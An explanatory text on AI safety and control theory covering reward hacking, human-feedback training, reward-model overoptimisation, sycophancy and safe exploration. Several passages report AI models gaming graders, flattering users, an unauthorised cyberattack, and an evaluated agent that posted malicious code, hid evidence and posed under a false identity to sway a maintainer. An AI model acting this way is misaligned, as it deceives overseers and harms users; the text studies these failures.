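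In a related experiment, Roth and colleagues let three models remember up to ten word games in a row. The models often played several games before they first opened the solution file, but once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again, much as Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016. Remembering the first hack may make the next one more likely, or the model may have been more inclined to cheat from the start in the runs with an early hack. The experiment does not fully separate these two explanations.

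### Punishing the agent or repairing the sensor

A developer who detects reward hacking can have a second model watch for cheating and subtract reward whenever it finds any. METR warned that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. In control terms, the monitor becomes part of the sensor, and the agent learns to exploit its errors as it would any other sensor error. METR concluded that if blatant cheating disappeared, evaluators would need to look harder before believing that the problem had gone. The same caution applies to the low rates of reward hacking in 2026.

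The alternative is to use each detected case to fix the scoring instead of punishing the agent. In Thaman's tests of such fixes, stricter checks, protected scoring files, less access to unneeded files and other measures cut the average rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks the models completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These protections are technically simple, but many existing tests lack them. Thaman expects the gains to shrink as models get better at finding subtle flaws, unless designers keep improving the scoring too.

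## Human judgement as the feedback signal

Thaman's repairs worked because a program could check whether an agent had done each task properly. No program can check whether a summary is fair, or whether an office is as clean as its owner would like. For such tasks, developers use human judgement as the sensor. But people are slow and expensive, and an agent in training makes far more attempts than they could inspect.

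Amodei and colleagues called this problem *scalable oversight*. For their cleaning robot, the ideal measure would be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the office. If training takes 10,000 attempts and each inspection takes three hours, the inspections take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. The designer therefore uses quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in, or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These are practical to run after every attempt, but they miss some of what the user cares about, such as a scratched table or a mess under the rug, which a thorough inspector would notice.

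### Learning from occasional rewards

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent makes many attempts, called episodes. Its designers judge it on all of them, but it sees its reward for only a small fraction. In one version, it sees the reward for a random selection of episodes. In another, it requests the reward when that would be most useful for learning, and the designers want it to make few requests.

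The agent would learn very slowly if it ignored every episode without a reward. It can use those episodes to learn how the environment works, such as how far a push moves a chair, and it can also learn to predict the missing rewards. A cleaning robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection well, and later that visible dirt predicts the user's answer well. The robot also has to learn when each substitute stops being reliable.

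*Concrete Problems* first suggested a deliberately easy experiment. An agent would practise a standard control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but see its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The experiment would test whether the agent could learn nearly as quickly as with a reward every time. The paper argued that success was likely because the reward in such tasks is so simple. A harder version used Atari video games, where the agent would receive a few direct rewards and otherwise see only the score on the screen. The designer could then let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one, to test for reward hacking.

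Concrete Problems also suggests that rare but reliable evaluations could make agents more open. A cleaning robot, for example, might hide a mess under the rug. If its reward is the user's first reaction, hiding the mess increases its reward. If its reward comes from a full inspection, hiding the mess gains nothing. It also makes the user's first reaction useless for estimating the real reward, which the robot must do in every episode without an inspection. The argument holds only if the inspector looks under the rug. When the careful evaluation has the same blind spot as the quick one, the agent has no reason to avoid exploiting it.

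Delegation is another way to reduce the number of human evaluations. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, each covering a long period, and assigns sub-agents to carry them out. It rewards the sub-agents for completing their tasks, and they do the same with the agents below them, down to the level that moves a robot's arms. The agents at the bottom then get constant feedback, even though people judge only the overall result, and only occasionally.

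But each of these internal rewards is another substitute. Amodei and colleagues noted that a sub-agent's actions may not serve the top-level agent's goal, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the goals of the people above it. Delegation requires fewer human evaluations, but each level adds a measurement that can go wrong.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and Amodei tried one of these ideas the next year with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw a hand-written reward. Their system ran four steps at the same time:

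1. The agent acts in its environment, and the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A reward model adjusts its weights to predict these choices.
4. The agent adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Its behaviour changes, which supplies new clips for the first step.

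The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip. Let R_A be the total for clip A and R_B the total for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 3 and 2 give 73%. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other. If the model predicted A but the person picks B, training raises B's total relative to A's. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This keeps the prediction below 95% however large the gap, so one careless click distorts the training less.

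The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero and no score that means "good enough".

In control terms, the agent's policy is the controlled system, the reinforcement learning algorithm is the controller, and its changes to the policy's weights are the actuator. Nosrati and colleagues describe training from human feedback in much the same way. The sensor consists of a person, who judges slowly, and a reward model, which extends that person's judgements to behaviour nobody has watched. In the fast inner loop, the reward model scores the agent's behaviour and the learning algorithm updates the policy. In the slow outer loop, people judge the new behaviour, and their judgements are used to recalibrate the reward model.

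The slow loop needed little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. For one Atari game, the computing cost about $25 and the labour about $36 at the US minimum wage.

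Unlike the robotics tasks and games, backflips had no true reward to compare with. A simulated hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Writing a formula for a good backflip is hard, as is demonstrating one by working the robot's joints, but telling which of two attempts looks better is much easier.

The method failed on the game Qbert, where agents that learned from human feedback never got past the first level. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, so people may not have seen enough to judge a move. To learn more from each comparison, the researchers also trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

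In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues cut the slow loop by gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early comparisons covered only a beginner's play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model captured only part of what mattered there. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

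### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Developers soon applied the method to language models, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising against a fixed reward model. Asking people often enough would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score from the large one.

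The simplest method is *best-of-n*. The language model writes *n* answers, the small reward model scores them, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. A larger *n* means more optimisation. Gao and colleagues described the amount by *d*, the distance between the original model and the optimised one. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n,

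d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so the best of 16 answers has a distance of about 1.4, and the best of 1,000 about 2.4. With the original model's average score set to zero, the results closely fitted

true score = d(a − b·d)

Here *a* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly it bends back down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the original model's, and beyond that they are worse. In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b), so a reward model with half the *b* allows twice the distance and twice the gain at the peak.

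| Distance d | True score with b = 0.1 | True score with b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |

These values of *a* and *b* only illustrate the shape. To reach d = 5 by best-of-n, the model would have to write about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues tested at most 60,000, which gives a distance of about 3.2. They also found that *b* falls smoothly as the reward model grows, so a larger reward model can withstand more optimisation.

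The small reward model's score kept rising while the true score fell, so a developer who watched only the reward model's score would have seen steady progress.

Simple random error in the reward model would not produce this fall. Suppose its score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Harder selection still finds better answers, but their true quality rises half as fast as their score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favours very long answers, for which the pattern no longer holds. The researchers had seen this in other experiments,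 where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights instead of choosing among its answers, produced a similar rise and fall, with the formula d(a − b·ln d). Gao and colleagues used this formula to estimate the value of fresh feedback. If developers divide the training into *k* equal stretches and build a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by b·d·ln k. Each doubling of *k* adds about 0.69·b·d, so the gain from each additional round shrinks. This is consistent with the Pong result, but it is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round.

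In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out a formula for how much human feedback a given amount of optimisation needs, which had been unclear. They proved it for a simplified model, then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the divergence that the developer allows, whichever is smaller. Allowing less divergence than the comparisons support gives up some of the possible gain, while allowing more risks over-optimisation.

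Simply collecting more comparisons is therefore a very inefficient way to improve a model. Once the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm of that number, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. New comparisons of the model's current answers may work better, because the formula assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing which would matter.

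Both sets of experiments leave out errors in human judgement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. A large reward model stands in for the human, and its preferences are treated as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to *look* as if it was grasping a ball. New comparisons from the same viewpoint would not correct this, since the same trick would fool people again. The reward model could match their judgements perfectly and still be wrong.

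### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

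OpenAI trained its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

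OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but an example with invented numbers can show why they matter. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the clicks score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the clicks make up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.69. At 40% the two answers tie, and at 50% the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, so a modest change in the weights can determine whether the model becomes more candid or more flattering.

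Before its release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

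The user trial was a poor check on this error because it measured how much people liked the answers, as did the new training signal, so the two were likely to share the same fault. The expert testers had a more independent view, but they could offer only an impression, while the other results came as numbers.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Its staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they quickly removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the full one after about five. This was fast for a fault that had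 passed every formal check, and it was possible because OpenAI still had the earlier model, though restoring it could not undo any decisions users had already made on bad advice.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That's a better measure of advice, since someone may enjoy being told to quit a job and regret it a year later. But the feedback would take longer to arrive, so OpenAI would have to make smaller corrections.

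### Automated graders

As of 2026, training still typically includes a stand-in for people's preferences, either as a separate reward model or learned implicitly. Agents that write code or use tools also learn from automated graders, such as programs that run tests and models that check for broken rules. Automated judgements cost far less than a person's time, which removes much of the bottleneck that Amodei and colleagues described, but somebody still has to make sure the grader measures the right thing.

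*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) examines the incentives in this kind of training. It starts from an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Baum's analysis, an agent gains reward for accomplishing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If the agent earns 10 points by breaking a rule and 6 by keeping it, and loses 20 if caught, breaking the rule yields more reward on average whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. A 100-point penalty would lower that threshold to 4% but would not eliminate the incentive.

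Baum argues that under these conditions, training can favour an agent that treats a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. A better monitor raises the chance of detection, but more training can lower it by making the agent better at evasion. Separate training in good behaviour may not help enough if the agent can tell which kind of training it is in. The argument is about what the reward favours, and how far a real model follows that incentive depends on what it tries during training and what it had learned before.

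A low rate of cheating doesn't answer that question either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on that reasoning. For example, a model may consider passing a program's tests by writing in the expected answers, conclude that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly instead. Another model may solve it properly without ever thinking about the score. A grader that sees only the finished program can't tell the two models apart, so in control terms the difference is unobservable. It could still matter a great deal in a task with a weak grader or none.

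### Can better feedback keep pace?

Christiano, who did much to develop training from human feedback, now doubts that it will be enough. In November 2026 he spoke in Toronto alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that they called the method a "temporary band-aid" because it gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. They also warned that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants.

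His example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub, where it needed a human maintainer's approval. It then hid evidence of what it had done and used a false identity to pose as a user of the software and persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows an agent trying to manipulate the person whose approval it needed, which is close to the coercion that Amodei and colleagues had warned of in 2016.

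Gao and colleagues, however, found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, so a more capable model did not automatically exploit more errors. Larger reward models, more comparisons and fresh feedback all helped, as did Thaman's repairs. But Gao and colleagues studied models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could.

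In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Much of the disagreement is about which errors will matter most. A reward model can be wrong about what people prefer, and the experiments show that developers can reduce this error with more data and larger reward models, though each further reduction takes much more data or a much larger model. People can also misjudge the work itself. The robot hand and the 2025 update both involved this second error, and a reward model that copied people's preferences more accurately would have preserved it.

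The backflip was easy to judge because anyone could see whether the robot had landed upright. Hinton compares supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Automated graders can help where a program can check the result, such as a mathematical proof or code with a precise specification. For advice, research plans and safety arguments, the grader is likely to be another AI model. It will help only to the extent that it catches mistakes people miss, and people need some way to find out whether it does.

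## Safe exploration: keeping a learning system recoverable

Human raters and automated graders judge what an agent has already done. When a simulated robot botches a backflip, a bad score afterwards is enough, because the robot can try again. A real cleaning robot that pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet may not get a second attempt. Designers have to prevent such mistakes, which is difficult because a learning agent learns partly by taking actions whose results it can't yet predict.

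### Why learning involves risk

Suppose a cleaning robot knows a way of mopping that earns 6 points per room. Another way might earn 10 points or only 2, and the robot can only find out by trying it. If it always picks the method that has done best so far, it may stay at 6 points forever. *Exploration* means taking an action that looks worse on current information to learn from the result.

Common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy, for example, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. If a robot takes 1,000 actions a day and 5% of them are random, it takes 50 random actions a day. If one in a hundred of those would wreck something, the robot wrecks something about every two days. Other methods treat every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise, so a cleaning robot would eventually, and deliberately, try its mop on an electrical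 outlet. Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do even more harm than random actions.

Concrete Problems suggests that much of the risk of exploration is unnecessary. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge of tigers to see that the book is safer.

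In practice, engineers often handled the problem with a fixed rule. The 2016 paper's example is a robot helicopter that learns to fly by trial and error. Whenever it gets too close to the ground, a hard-coded routine overrides the learned policy and spins the propellers to gain height. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in more ways than anyone could list.

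Even for the helicopter, what counts as "too close" to the ground depends on how fast it is descending. Suppose it can slow its descent by at most 5 m/s every second. If it is sinking at 2 m/s, it can stop within 0.4 metres, but at 20 m/s it needs 40 metres. A rule that triggers a takeover at a height of 10 metres will therefore interrupt a gentle landing and still fail to save the helicopter from a fast dive.

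### The 2016 proposals

Amodei and colleagues described several more general approaches, many of which researchers were already studying. All of them require some knowledge of the danger in advance, but they differ in what must be known.

*Bounded exploration* lets the agent act freely within a region where even the worst action does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since a person or another program will have time to rescue it. The designer has to know where the region ends and, with a model of the environment, can also calculate whether an action would take the agent outside it.

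*Trusted policy oversight* allows any action from which a known, reliable policy could still recover. The helicopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can pull it out in time. This allows much more than a fixed region does, but it needs a model good enough to predict the recovery.

Agents can also explore in simulation, where crashes do no harm. No simulator captures every complex situation, so some real exploration will probably always be needed. *Concrete Problems* suggested that an agent could learn about dangers in the simulator and then behave more cautiously outside it. Another option is to start from expert demonstrations and let the agent stray only a limited distance from them. But experts rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations may not show how to get out of it, such as how to recover a helicopter from a stall.

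Human checks have the same bottleneck as human feedback, and some actions happen too fast for anyone to review. The agent also has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. That is easier for a helicopter, which can hover, than for a car in the fast lane, which can't safely stop.

Another line of work changes the agent's objective. A gamble that gains 6 points 99% of the time and loses 500 points 1% of the time gains 0.94 points on average, so an agent that maximises average reward will accept it every time. An agent trained to maximise its worst-case reward, or penalised for variation in its rewards, may refuse.

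Bounded exploration and trusted policies both raise the question of which states still allow recovery, and control engineers have a precise way to answer it.

### The safe set of a braking car

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give the example of a self-driving car approaching a traffic jam. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision at once, but it can make a later one unavoidable. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the stationary traffic is 50 metres ahead, the car can stop with 10 metres to spare.

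A one-second delay exceeds this margin. The car covers 20 metres before the brakes come on, has only 30 metres left to stop, and hits the traffic at 10 m/s.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no rule, which for a car means every state in which it isn't touching anything. The *safe set* contains the states from which some course of action can still avoid failure forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. An alarm triggered only by collisions would go off too late to prevent the crash.

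The *safety value function* turns this into a number. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, here the gap to the traffic. Then

V(x) = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest future l

The car's best policy is to brake fully and immediately. The gap is then smallest when the car comes to rest, so V is the current gap minus the stopping distance.

| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Stopping distance (m) | V (m) |
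|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 30 | 50 | 90 | −40 |

The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. It contains every region in which a controller could keep the car safe, which is why *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes V as the least conservative safety certificate. An exploring agent can take any action while V is well above zero. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) points out that the value function also provides the recovery action, because the safest action is the one that keeps V as high as possible.

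### Working backwards from failure

Most systems have no neat formula for V, so engineers compute it by *reachability analysis*. If time moves in steps, V satisfies

V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the best V(next state)

A state is therefore only as safe as its present margin or the best state the controller can reach next, whichever is worse. The calculation begins with the margins and repeats this step until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the step becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The states with negative V form the *backward reachable tube*, from which failure will follow whatever the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes the tube from the reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to the target at one exact moment. Safety analysis uses the tube because a crash at any time counts as a failure.

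The calculation can also allow for disturbances. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) treats this as a game in which the controller maximises the margin and the disturbance minimises it. If patches of the road might cut the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is 50 metres, which uses up the 10 metres the car had to spare.

The resulting guarantee covers every disturbance within the limits the designer chose, but none outside them. Wider limits cover more disturbances but make the system more cautious. Bajcsy and Fisac note that engineers without good models of human behaviour have traditionally assumed the worst about other people, which often makes automated systems overly cautious even in ordinary encounters.

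The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. If a computer stores V for 100 values of each variable, a car described by its gap and speed needs 10,000 entries. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified aircraft model with eight variables, which would need 10 quadrillion entries.

### The control barrier condition

An engineer who can't compute the full safe set may be able to find a smaller region that a controller can stay inside. A *barrier function* h describes such a region by being positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. Hobbs and colleagues cite a theorem by Nagumo that, under some technical conditions, the system stays inside as long as h is not decreasing whenever the system is on the edge.

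A controller that waited for the edge would then have to brake as hard as it could. The *control barrier condition* spreads the correction out:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The value of h may fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge itself. The constant α determines how long the controller can wait before slowing the decline.

For the car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, the same as V. If the car brakes at a rate b, then h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/5). With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes b ≥ 5(1 − h/v). At 20 m/s this requires the following:

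| Gap (m) | h (m) | Least braking allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 |

A *safety filter* compares each command with this minimum. At a gap of 50 metres, it leaves a learning agent's command of 3 m/s² unchanged but raises a command of 1 m/s² to the minimum of 2.5 m/s².

The proof that the car never hits the traffic holds only if the gap and speed readings are accurate, the filter reacts without delay, and the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, but the filter would still calculate 40.

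### Backup manoeuvres in fighter aircraft

A barrier function for a complicated machine can be as hard to find as the safe set itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way round this. It is essentially the trusted policy of 2016 in a form that a computer can check many times a second. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, and the filter simulates it from the current state. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling at a constant height, the current state is safe too. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs of this type.

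This method excludes part of the safe set. If the only backup is braking, the filter will classify a car as unrecoverable even when it could have steered round the obstacle. A longer backup manoeuvre can recover the system from more states, but small errors in the model add up over the extra time.

The filter's big advantage for machine learning is that it doesn't depend on how the supervised controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers needn't repeat the safety proof when the controller changes. A learning agent's policy changes with every update, so a proof about the policy itself would soon be out of date. Designers often call such a filter a *shield* when they use it during training.

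Singletary and colleagues tested a backup filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. The filter mixed the pilot's commands with the backup's rather than switching abruptly, and gave the backup more weight as the aircraft neared a limit. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them. The researchers count all 14 tests as successes.

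In another test, the filter was set to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force went outside those limits by fractions of a g. The researchers attributed this to the lag between a command and the aircraft's response. Their equations treat the aircraft as a single point, leave out wind, and include only a simple lag that never overshoots. The overshoot was harmless here, but it shows that a guarantee that holds for the equations can fail for the aircraft.

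The best-known filter in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16s have carried since late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, aircraft performance and a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, though the pilot can override it.

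In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As it fell, an instructor in another jet shouted over the radio for the student to recover, but had no way to move the student's controls. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the moment of the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

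*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system intervenes later than a human pilot would, so that it doesn't interfere with the mission. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command likewise lists activating only when necessary as a requirement. Intervening late leaves less room for error in the map or the predicted path, so the developers had to test the system heavily. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one round of tests before the system entered service.

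Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, but the company's page dates from around 2019, so the true total may well be higher. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

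The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that controlled flight into terrain, where a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, so these are the developers' own figures. A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but each save is a case where an aircraft was about to hit the ground.

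Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its task is unusually well suited to a filter because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and one manoeuvre works almost every time. As with the helicopter example in Concrete Problems, the designers could name the danger in advance. A cleaning robot in an office is harder to protect this way, because nobody has a map of everything it could break and no single manoeuvre will get it out of every kind of trouble.

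### Learning under a cost limit

An agent can learn from the harm it does even if nobody can model the hazards. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, it receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for each harmful event, such as a collision. It is trained to maximise the expected reward J while keeping the expected cost C at or below a limit d.

The usual method combines the two into one objective, J − λ·C. The *multiplier* λ acts as a price on harm. If it is too low, the agent exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the agent avoids harm by getting little done. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, and it shifts as the agent improves. The algorithm therefore adjusts λ after every round of training and never lets it fall below zero:

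λ(new) = λ(old) + K·(C − d)

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this as integral control in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The limit is the set point, the measured cost is the sensor reading, and λ is a running total of past errors. λ grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. By then λ is much too high and drives the cost far below the limit. λ then falls, but it reaches its lowest point only when the cost is back at the limit and rising.

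An invented example shows the cycle. Suppose that in each round, pursuing reward raises the cost by 4 and the multiplier lowers it by λ, with K = 1. The correct value of λ is then 4. In the last two columns, the multiplier also includes a proportional term equal to half the current excess.

| Round | Cost above limit, integral only | λ | Cost above limit, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
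| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | −4 | 4 | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | −0.1 | 4.2 |

With the integral rule alone, the cycle repeats forever. The multiplier passes through its correct value twice in each cycle, but each time the cost is 4 above or below the limit. Adding the proportional term makes the swings die out, because it raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below.

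Stooke and colleagues used all three parts of the PID rule. The derivative part responds only when the cost is rising, so it can act before a violation without slowing a fall in the cost. They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals in an arena full of hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints.

With the ordinary multiplier, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. A proportional term removed most of the oscillation. In the four environments where the researchers varied K widely, it also reduced the total violation during training at all but the highest values of K. Adding a derivative term removed the overshoot in the task where they tested it.

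A very large K can also stop the oscillation, but in one of the hardest tasks it made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the agent earned less reward. The proportional term let the agent keep learning its task in every round.

*Saute RL* (2022) is less encouraging. It found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary multiplier method, even after a lot of tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier, and 19.9 for an agent under no constraint. In the worst 1% of results, the cost was at least 83 with PID and at least 64 with the ordinary multiplier. The paper's own method, which tells the agent how much of its safety budget remains, averaged 0.2. The paper was comparing rival methods with its own, but the result suggests that damping the multiplier helps in some settings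 and does little in others.

Constrained reinforcement learning needs no equations for the robot or its surroundings, but it guarantees much less than a safety filter. The proofs that the agent ends up within the limit require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may break the limit many times first. The limit also applies only to an average. If it is 25, an agent can incur zero cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth and still meet it. The cost signal also arrives only after the robot has caused damage, which is acceptable for scratches and wear but not for the wet mop in the outlet.

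### Unfamiliar conditions

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets later. For example, a car that learned to brake on dry roads may meet ice. If ice cuts its braking to 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 50 metres, the dry-road calculation still gives a margin of 10 metres, but the true value of V is −150.

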